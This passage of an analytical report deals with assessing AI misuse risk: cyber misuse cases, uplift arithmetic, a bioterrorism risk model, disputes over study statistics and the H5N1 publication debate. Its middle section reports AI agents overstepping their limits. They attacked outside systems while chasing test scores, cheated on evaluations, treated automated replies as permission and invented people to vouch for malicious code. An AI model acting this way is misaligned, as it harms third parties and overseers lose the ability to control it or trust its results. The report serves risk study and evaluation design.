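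The Last Ones tests almost the opposite skills. The model has to move across a network, which few of these users asked Claude to do, and it gains nothing by avoiding detection because nothing in the test would detect it. A low score would therefore be weak evidence of how much help most of these attackers were getting.

The exercise still tests something important. On Anthropic's risk scale of 0 to 100, the 54 accounts that used Claude to move through networks averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. Some of this gap may exist because the score weights such activity heavily. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all the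 accounts Anthropic banned.

The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to risk. The only actor known to have received a risk score of 100 ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. That actor used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The campaign stood out because Claude Code chained the steps together and carried them out with little human direction. ATT&CK has no category for this, so a team that tested each technique in the catalogue separately would miss the ability that mattered most, which a complete simulated attack does test.

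Anthropic makes a broader claim in the cyber part of its September 2026 threat report. It accepts that AI could find new software flaws and ways to exploit them on a large scale, but it sees a greater danger in AI letting people work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources across all stages of an attack.

Suppose an intrusion takes 100 hours of skilled work, 10 of them spent finding a new flaw. A model that only found the flaw, and did so instantly, would save 10 hours. A model that halved the time for every part would save 50 hours, and it would also help attackers who get in without a new flaw.

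Several of Anthropic's cases match this description. One member of a criminal group got into most of his known victims' systems with stolen or leaked credentials he had collected automatically. Another member broke into a software supplier and took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, belonging to over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. A Russian espionage operation with more than 20 targets used agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products recognised it. Zero Energy's automated defences test part of this contest between attackers and defenders, but no human team studies the attack and responds.

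The evidence is weaker for the comparison with new flaws. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) also describes a Chinese operation, partly run by undergraduates, in which Claude helped find more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a single month. Anthropic found no cyber misuse of its Mythos models, which had extra safeguards and are its most capable at finding flaws. The claim therefore describes what attackers did with weaker models, and it may not hold once they can freely use something like GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, that model found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to take full control.

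Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed its release. This is compatible with Anthropic's claim, since a real attack needs more than the skills those tests measure. It is also possible that safeguards worked or that attackers had not yet caught up.

### Attacks that no user requested

The banned accounts and the threat report concern people who misused Claude. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked, or tried to attack, outside systems without anyone asking them to.

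OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that agents from one of its internal cyber tests had probably carried it out. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

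The agents caused this harm as a side effect of pursuing a good score, and no malicious user was involved. A milder form of the same behaviour seems to be common. AISI's *Blog* reports that in July AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Some of the breaches happened as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency, malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident.

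All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched its records for other cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts, and found nothing else as serious. The companies were still breached, but these incidents are weaker evidence of disregard for limits than the Hugging Face attack, because a model that believed its instructions would have mistaken a real company for part of the exercise.

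AISI's own incident, between 25 and 28 July, had a different cause. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

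In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's volunteer maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was careful.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, but this rate is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to treat going beyond the test as the only way to finish. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

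OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. AISI says it did not tell the agents to avoid the open internet or deceiving people, because it had not thought models with safety training needed to be told. The software developer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had open internet access and no classifiers. His point about the test design is fair, but people also give agents internet access and difficult goals in ordinary work. The lack of classifiers distinguishes the test from public use more than the internet access does.

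### A simulation of the same behaviour

AISI next tried to measure this behaviour in a simulation with imitation internet targets and no live systems. It gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a security test with a limited scope, again with the classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results.

GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The attacks targeted the software supply chain, meaning code that other people's programs depend on. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such an attack.

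GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. An evaluator who counted only requests for permission would have rated GPT-6 Astra the most cautious of the three.

The percentages combine how often a model attempts an attack with how often it succeeds:

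share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose one model attempts an attack in 30% of runs and nearly always succeeds, while another attempts one in 60% of runs but succeeds in a tenth of those attempts. The first would score close to 30% and the second 6%, although the second attempts attacks twice as often. AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned activities in general at a higher rate, so greater skill alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

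AISI's main reservation is that models may notice the simulation and behave differently. This could bias the result in either direction, because a model might overstep more often when it believes nobody can be hurt, or less often when it suspects a test.

OpenAI's own tests in realistic browsing and office settings were more favourable, with GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. Both findings can be true, since a model that behaves safely in office work may still behave recklessly in a hacking exercise. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI left the less favourable independent findings out of its launch announcement, though it described them in the model's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution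 to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Capability, intent and behaviour

If an assessment assumes a malicious user, it examines what that person could achieve with the model. Even a well-run uplift study of amateur hackers would not have predicted the Hugging Face attack, because nobody at OpenAI was trying to break into Hugging Face.

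Evaluators therefore have to examine three things separately. A simulated network such as Zero Energy shows what a model can do when told to attack. Uplift studies and misuse records help show who would want to use that ability and how much it would help them. Behavioural tests show what a model with that ability does when it has a legitimate task and no permission to attack. A reassuring result on one does not make the others unnecessary. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy but still took unsanctioned action against real targets in AISI's July tests.

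The two kinds of harm also need different safeguards, and OpenAI now plans for both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself. Filters that block criminals' requests do little to prevent harm by an agent whose user asked for something harmless, so containment and monitoring matter more in that case.

The number of runs matters as much for unrequested harm as the number of criminals does for misuse. If one run in 100,000 leads to an attack on an outside system, a developer that runs an agent a million times a day should expect ten attacks a day, but a test of 122 runs would almost certainly find none.

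Running more tests carries risks, because tests caused the incidents of that summer. Evaluators switch off safeguards and set very hard problems to see the most a model can do, which also makes accidents more likely and more serious. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access and is adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress.

Stricter containment could make a model look weaker by denying it tools that a real attacker would have. For Zero Energy, this effect seems to have been small. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran every attempt without internet access and that GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded all 12 times.

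## What results on some pathways say about total risk

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on Zero Energy concern one simulated network, and the Active Site trial's null result concerns a few laboratory tasks. Someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know how many extra attacks it would lead to and how bad they would be. Estimating that from these results takes simple arithmetic and several numbers that no uplift study measures.

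### Multiplying along a pathway

Suppose a harm pathway has k steps. Call p1 the probability that someone who starts will complete the first step, p2 the probability that someone who has completed the first will also complete the second, and so on up to pk. The probability P of completing the whole pathway is:

P = p1 × p2 × ... × pk

An invented pathway has four steps, with success probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, so P is 0.02, or one success in 50 attempts. The table shows what happens if AI makes the first step, the second step, or both easier.

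| What AI changes | Step probabilities | P | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 |
| First step | 0.96, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.024 | 1.2 times |
| Second step | 0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.06 | 3 times |
| Both | 0.96, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.072 | 3.6 times |

AI adds 16 percentage points at the first step and 20 at the second, but it multiplies the success rate by 1.2 at the first and by 3 at the second. Most people could already complete the first step, so even a perfect model could raise P by a factor of at most 1.25 by helping with it. A team that tested only that step could never find a large uplift. For a single step in a pathway, the ratio is therefore more informative than the difference, and the ratios for separate steps multiply (1.2 × 3 = 3.6).

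Multiplying the probabilities of each step only works if each probability describes people who have completed the earlier steps. Researchers often measure steps on separate groups, or let everyone attempt every step, and multiplying those results can give an estimate that is far off. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance at each of four steps, while the other half have a 10% chance at each. Averaged over everyone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives about 6%. The true figure is about 33%, because nearly everyone who reaches the later steps is skilled.

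Separate tests can also overstate the chance of finishing if each one starts from good material. A shortcut may get someone through the first step quickly but leave them with material too poor for the third.

In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by telling the experts to rate each step of a plan as if all earlier steps had succeeded. They also asked for an estimate for the whole plan, which is safer than multiplying the average scores for the steps.

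### Adding up the pathways

The expected number of successful attacks in a year, E, is a sum over all the pathways:

E = n1 × P1 + n2 × P2 + ... + nm × Pm

Here m is the number of pathways, n1 is the number of attempts per year on the first pathway, P1 is the probability that one of those attempts succeeds, and so on. Multiplying each term by the average number of deaths per success gives expected deaths instead of expected attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one tries.

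Suppose there are only two pathways. Researchers study pathway A and find that AI makes no difference to it. Nobody tests pathway B, where AI raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%.

| Pathway | Attempts per year | Success without AI | Success with AI | Attacks without AI | Attacks with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (tested) | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B (untested) | 100 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
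| Total | 110 | | | 0.3 | 0.7 |

An attempt on B is still only a quarter as likely to succeed as one on A, but ten times as many people try B. The expected number of attacks has therefore more than doubled, even though the study of A is correct. Recruiting more participants for that study would not reveal the increase.

These figures assume that nobody changes pathway. Suppose a better model raises B's success rate to 5%, above A's 2%, and the ten people who would have tried A all switch to B. B then has 110 attempts and 5.5 expected attacks. Without the switch, the two pathways together would have had 5.2. Anyone monitoring only A would see its attacks fall to zero and might credit safeguards for the drop.

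Switching matters more when one pathway is deadlier. If a successful attack kills 1,000 people on A and 10 on B, expected deaths fall from 201 a year before AI to 55 after everyone switches, even though there are about 18 times as many attacks. Real groups do switch, as the cult Aum Shinrikyo did when it turned to sarin, a chemical weapon, after failing several times to make biological weapons, which Righetti notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025).

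### GovAI's model of one lone-actor scenario

Luca Righetti wrote that report for GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy. He estimated every number in the calculation for a single scenario, in which one person, or a group of up to five, starts an epidemic with an engineered virus and no terrorist organisation or state directs them. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His formula is:

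expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money.
- L is the share of them who could do the laboratory work if they had the equipment.
- O is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding detection.
- R is the share who would try in a given year.
- E is the probability that a release grows into an epidemic (not the expected number of attacks, as above).
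- D is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti then asked what would follow if a future AI system met two conditions and nobody added safeguards. The first is that a randomised trial shows AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who complete the laboratory work by ten percentage points. The second is that expert judges rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

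| | Without such AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs who could do the laboratory work | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates who could | 1% | 11% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
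| Expected deaths per year, reviewers' median | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Most of the increase comes from graduates, because there are so many of them. Righetti estimates that about 20 million have enough money, compared with 150,000 biology PhDs. The number of graduates who could do the laboratory work (A × L) rises from 200,000 to 2.2 million, while the number of PhDs only doubles, from 30,000 to 60,000. He assumes that, without AI, a PhD is ten times as likely as a graduate to attempt an attack. Even so, his estimate is a good argument for testing people with modest training, and it weighs against SecureBio's guess that the first AI-assisted attackers will be people who could almost have carried out an attack without AI.

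An uplift trial can inform L and part of O, but it cannot measure R. Righetti rates the evidence for L, R and E as low. He puts R at about 0.03 per million graduates a year and assumes AI would double it. If R were actually ten times lower for everyone, expected deaths with and without AI would both be ten times lower, and the ratio between them would stay the same. The estimate that risk rises about sevenfold is therefore firmer than the estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year, but a company weighing the cost of safeguards needs to know the number of deaths.

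Righetti's ranges also extend much further above his central estimates than below them. An average over all possibilities would be higher than 14,000 because it would include the small chance of a catastrophe.

The model also accounts for how long people persist. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort doubles, so 32% of those who put in a month continue to three months and 8% to a year. Persistence also affects uplift. If AI raises the chance of completing a step from 10% to 30%, uplift is threefold for someone who tries once. Someone who makes ten independent tries would succeed 65% of the time without AI and 97% with it, an uplift of 1.5 times. A short trial could therefore overstate uplift for the most determined attackers, although most people would give up much sooner.

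Righetti chose a narrow scenario so he could study it in depth, and he suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from such AI. This holds if AI does not reduce the risk from other pathways. The risks from states, larger groups and other kinds of biological weapon would each need a separate estimate.

Other teams want to fill in such formulas for many scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with numbers for attackers who use little or no AI, uses experts' estimates of how much a given benchmark score would change each number, and combines those estimates by simulation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes one way to get such estimates, in which researchers showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve and asked how likely attackers with such a model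 would be to complete a particular step. This turns a benchmark score into a probability, but the probability is still the experts' opinion, and the method doesn't cover pathways that nobody listed.

### Averages and false alarms

Testing more pathways makes a team less likely to miss one, but averaging the results can mislead. If AI triples success on one task out of ten and leaves the other nine unchanged, average uplift is (3 + 9) / 10 = 1.2. If the ten tasks are steps in one pathway, the chance of completing it has tripled, not risen by 20%. If they are separate pathways, each should be weighted by its share of attacks before AI. For example, if the tripled pathway accounted for half of all attacks, the total doubles.

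Broad testing also produces false alarms. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. In ten independent tests of a useless model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about a study with 12 outcomes and four subgroups, which makes 48 tests. If those tests were independent, the chance would be about 91%.

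The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each result has to meet a 0.5% threshold, and the overall chance of a false alarm returns to about 5%. But the correction also makes real effects harder to detect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect in a single test has only about a 50% chance after correcting for ten tests.

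### The dispute over OpenAI's 2024 study

This trade-off caused a public argument in early 2024. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people with at least one university biology course on five stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how difficult they found the task.

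On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI used five measures across five stages and two groups of people, for a total of 50 comparisons. To correct for all 50, each result would have to meet a significance threshold of 0.1%. None did, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. But OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction.

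Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the footnote contained the real result. He wrote that the correction is meant for studies in which researchers try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. In his view, this study had an obvious hypothesis, that access to a language model makes people more accurate, and needed only one test. He concluded that OpenAI had understated the risk, probably by accident.

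Marcus is right about the single question of whether the model helped overall. A correction for 50 comparisons is appropriate for picking out one particular stage or measure, but it is far too strict for that question. His argument is weaker on when the test was chosen. A single test keeps its 5% false-alarm rate only if researchers choose it before seeing the data, and they could easily choose total accuracy after seeing that the accuracy results look the most striking.

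His other evidence is weaker. He noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better at all five stages, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if the results at each stage were independent. They were not independent, because the same people answered all five sets of questions. He also noted that at one stage, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 had no effect, a difference at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about 17% of the time.

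Marcus also inferred that experts were a greater worry than non-experts. But the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the non-experts, who were students, used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The groups differed in both expertise and AI system, so the effects of the two can't be separated in this study.

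OpenAI had already conceded part of the criticism in the study itself. It said that the sample was large enough to detect only very large effects, and that missing a real danger may do much more harm than raising a false alarm. These admissions fit badly with the words "at most", which set an upper limit, because a study that can detect only very large effects gives little basis for calling an effect mild.

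Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the dispute over the correction and also criticized the scoring. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, so someone who got everything else right could score about as badly as someone who got nothing right. This resembles a real attempt, in which an early failure stops the project, but a real attacker could notice the mistake and try again. The scoring could therefore hide help GPT-4 gave with the later steps.

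OpenAI also used a different biological agent for each task, so that no participant would learn a complete process. The precaution was sensible, but it means nobody can multiply the five results to get the chance of completing any one pathway.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers register their analysis before collecting data, correct leniently for multiple tests, and report results with and without the correction. If OpenAI had registered total accuracy as its main outcome, most of the argument with Marcus would have been unnecessary.

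### The threshold-exceedance method

Gupta and colleagues also used a framework with rules fixed in advance for Amazon's study. For each type of weapon, they divided participants into three groups. The first group wrote a plan with a search engine and returned on another day to revise it with the model. The second wrote plans without ever using the model, and the third used the model from the start.

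Uplift counts as material if at least one measure, such as the accuracy of one step, improves by at least 10% of its range and the improvement is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. The improvement must also appear both in plans written with the model from the start and in plans revised with it.

Requiring improvement in both writing new plans and revising existing ones reduces false alarms but misses more real effects. If a real effect has an 80% chance of showing up in each comparison, and the comparisons are independent, it has only a 64% chance of showing up in both. The requirement is also hard to justify in terms of risk, because an attacker who already has a plan needs help only with revising it. In the chemical scenario, the model's help with revising the non-scientific parts of plans came close to the threshold, but its help with writing new plans did not.

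The 10% rule has a different weakness. Suppose experts rate a step's chance of success at 1% without the model and 9% with it. If the other steps stay the same, the whole pathway becomes nine times as likely to succeed. But the step's chance rises by only 8 percentage points, so the increase would not count as material under the framework.

The framework also checks whether the assisted plans look reliable enough to work by comparing experts' estimates with the record of real plots. Experts gave the radiological plans a 23% chance of delivering the weapon, well above the 7% threshold, and the biological plans a 7% chance, below the 26% threshold. The thresholds come from past plots, and the radiological one rests on only three successes in 42. Types of weapon that have worked more often in the past get a higher threshold, so an estimate of 23% would raise a concern for radiological weapons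 but not for biological ones. This check does not measure uplift, because it ignores the plans people wrote without the model.

Publishing the rules is still useful because readers can see exactly what "no material uplift" means and disagree with it. In the biological scenario, 49 people used the model from the start and 90 first wrote plans without it. With groups of that size, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and the chance is lower after the correction. The biological result therefore does not rule out a smaller effect.

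### What a small null result leaves open

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For an outcome such as finishing a task, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0 × (1 − p0) + p1 × (1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

As before, p0 is the success rate without AI and p1 the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power, which means replacing 0.84 with 1.645.

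| Rise in success | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 25% | about 46 | about 76 |
| 5% to 10% | about 430 | about 715 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 | about 3,800 |

Detecting a rise in success rate from 5% to 10% takes about 860 people in total at 80% power. The Active Site trial had 153, less than a fifth of that number, and would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting such a rise. A doubling is even harder to detect when success is rarer, and success at a dangerous pathway is usually rare. But a doubling on a pathway that many people attempt could matter a great deal. In Righetti's scenario, doubling the risk would add about 2,000 expected deaths a year.

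Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to design studies that can detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. As the table shows, a study with 76 people in each group would almost certainly detect a fivefold rise from 5% to 25%, but would probably miss a doubling.

A null result can still rule out gains above a certain size. In the Active Site trial, a rough 95% interval for the gain from AI on the core tasks runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points. This excludes the ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario, but not a gain of five points. The tasks were not identical to the one he specified, but the trial is some evidence that models from mid-2025 had not reached his laboratory threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to state what their experiment does and does not have the power to show, and an interval like this does so compactly.

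Significant results from small studies also need caution. If the true gain is five points and each group has 75 people, only an observed gain of about eight points or more will be significant, so any gain the study detects will be an overestimate.

### Rule-in and rule-out findings

A rule-in finding is evidence that at least one harm pathway has become easier, and a good study of a single pathway can provide it. A rule-out finding is evidence that a stated set of pathways has not become materially easier. It requires evidence on every pathway in the set and does not apply to pathways outside it. In the example with pathways A and B, the null result for A is a sound rule-out finding for A, even though total risk more than doubles.

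According to Walsh, RAND concluded from a planning exercise that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this an overstatement, because the exercise tested only whether teams could write a plan. The exercise also had only 15 teams, so its result was weak evidence even about planning.

A rule-in finding also has limits. Uplift at one step may hardly change the whole pathway, as with the tractor repairs. Even if a whole pathway has become easier, total risk may not have risen, since AI might also help defenders or draw people away from something deadlier. But these are reasons to investigate further, and a company that has found one easier pathway would be unwise to assume that others have become harder.

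A narrow test can sometimes rule out a whole pathway, because the chance of completing a pathway can't be higher than the chance of completing its hardest step. If people with AI almost never manage one step, nobody needs to test the others. This works only if the step is unavoidable. Someone who can't make a material may be able to steal or buy it, and that is a different pathway. Ruling out harm in general would require a complete list of such alternatives, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

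Righetti has also argued that a model that fails a test of dangerous capabilities is probably safe, while one that succeeds may or may not be dangerous. This seems to conflict with the limits on rule-out findings, but whether Righetti's claim is true depends on the test. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before any testing. The table shows how the results of three invented tests would change that chance.

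| Test | Dangerous models that succeed | Harmless models that succeed | Chance of danger after success | Chance of danger after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, good elicitation | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| Easy questions, poor elicitation or the wrong pathway | 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| Realistic and very hard task | 60% | 2% | 88% | 9% |

Righetti's claim fits the first test well, which resembles the benchmarks that SecureBio defends as a way to rule out danger. The reverse holds for the very hard task, where success is alarming and failure is only moderately reassuring.

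Failing the second test is almost no evidence that a model is safe, because many dangerous models also fail it. The null result on RAND's cyber tasks is a real example, since a coding agent later solved all of them.

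## What publishing an assessment can reveal

Readers can't tell how reassuring a null result is unless they know what the evaluators asked, what answers they got and how they scored them. Some of those details would also be useful to an attacker. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

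### How a report can help an attacker

The most obvious danger is that a report reveals a method for causing harm. Bostrom calls this a data hazard, and his examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. In an AI assessment, the equivalent might be a successful attack plan, or a transcript in which a chatbot corrects a volunteer's mistake.

Deleting the details doesn't always remove the danger. Bostrom uses the term "idea hazard" for cases in which a general idea is enough to create a risk, because a capable reader can work out the rest. Knowing that something is possible can also help others repeat it. If evaluators report that novices with a chatbot completed a step that experts had thought too hard for novices, readers learn that the step is worth trying.

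A report can also do harm by drawing attention to information that is already public. An attacker has to search many possible methods for a good one, and a report that points to the most promising shortens the search. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Suppose a group is considering 50 routes to an attack, only two of which would work, and has time to explore five. If it chooses at random, it has about a 19% chance of including a workable route. If a published assessment narrows the list to ten routes, including both workable ones, the chance rises to about 78%, even though the report contains no instructions. Evaluators could narrow the list this way by naming the ten promising routes or by publishing sound findings that rule out the other 40.

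An attacker can use published comparisons between models to choose one. In its September 2026 tests of targeting and drone software, Anthropic named the models and gave each one's results. Such rankings are most sensitive for models that people can download. The developer of a closed model can add filters after the results come out, but nobody can recall a copy that someone has already downloaded. But the ranking also showed policymakers that filters on Claude alone would not be enough, and an attacker could learn much of it anyway by trying a few models.

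A report can also show which pathways nobody has tested. Anthropic wrote that its location tests did not closely resemble finding someone's exact position in near real time on a thinly populated battlefield. A reader might guess that safeguards for that use are weaker. This seems the least serious of these dangers, since an attacker can find a gap in a model's safeguards by trying requests. Without this caveat, honest readers might have assumed the tests covered more than they did.

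Broad assessments compare many pathways and models side by side, which mainly increases the risks of drawing attention to them and ranking them. A long unranked list reveals much less than a short list of the best options. A deep study of one pathway reveals little about the alternatives, but its full records could show exactly where people fail and what gets them past the obstacle. The conversations from the Active Site trial are a record of this kind, although the trial used a stand-in virus. Anthropic's drone tests are a milder example, since the company described the programming habits that distinguished its best model.

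Evaluators can reduce these dangers through their choice of tasks. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend testing general capabilities instead of a model's knowledge of particular pathogens, mainly because lists of pathogens go out of date. Results on general capabilities should also be safer to publish, since they don't point to a specific agent. The paper also describes "peaceful proxy" tests, which use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. These tests are mainly meant to prevent accidents, but evaluators can also publish more about a harmless task. They then have to show that success on the harmless task predicts success on the dangerous one, and that comparison may be sensitive.

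### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

Biologists argued over many of the same questions in 2011 and 2012. Two teams with US government funding had made flu viruses that had features of H5N1 bird flu and spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study how flu might spread between people. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin and Tokyo. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Before these experiments, nobody knew whether it could gain the ability to spread between mammals.

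The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel, whether the teams should publish. According to Nature's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the members studied the papers for five and a half weeks. On 21 November 2011 they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had never recommended such a restriction before. In 2005 it had supported full publication of work on the 1918 flu virus, a decision that its acting chair, Paul Keim, later somewhat regretted.

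The members defended their advice in a January 2012 article, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the possible harm was unusually large. In their view, governments needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals so that they could prepare, but spreading the methods widely would not be responsible. Arturo Casadevall at first worried that redaction was a slippery slope, but changed his mind because the work looked too easy to repeat. Another member, Michael Osterholm, stressed that nobody could take the information back once it was out. Butler and Ledford reported in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board also feared publication would prompt more laboratories to work on the viruses and make an accidental release more likely.

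Fouchier's team disagreed with the advice but "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. The scientific case for openness was that more researchers could check and use the work. In *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012), H5N1 researchers argued that if the virus could easily become airborne and stay virulent, governments would have to plan for far more deaths. They also said scientists knew almost nothing about what makes flu airborne, and that learning this would have direct practical uses.

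In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 participants together in Geneva. They agreed that the findings could help health officials spot dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also concluded that redacting these two papers was not workable, because no system existed for deciding who could see the redacted details, sending them to scientists around the world and keeping them confidential. Some participants added that the methods weren't new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

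The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further clarifications. The majority now believed that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the viruses did not seem to be both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. It also thought that withholding useful health information could damage cooperation with the countries where H5N1 was circulating.

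The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper still contained enough information to enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted its benefits, since existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. The paper might even create an attention hazard for health officials trying to prevent a pandemic, if too much attention to the changes seen in the laboratory distracted them from more important ones in nature.

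Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012. Fouchier's appeared in June, according to a New York Times report quoted by Emptywheel, a blog.

The vote supports full publication less strongly than it appears to. Officials had told the board that export controls and freedom-of-information laws in other countries made selective release impossible to arrange quickly, so members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Keim and several others said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access. Both the majority and the dissenters called for a secure way to share sensitive results, which would have been much easier to build before they needed it.

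### Who can check each form of release

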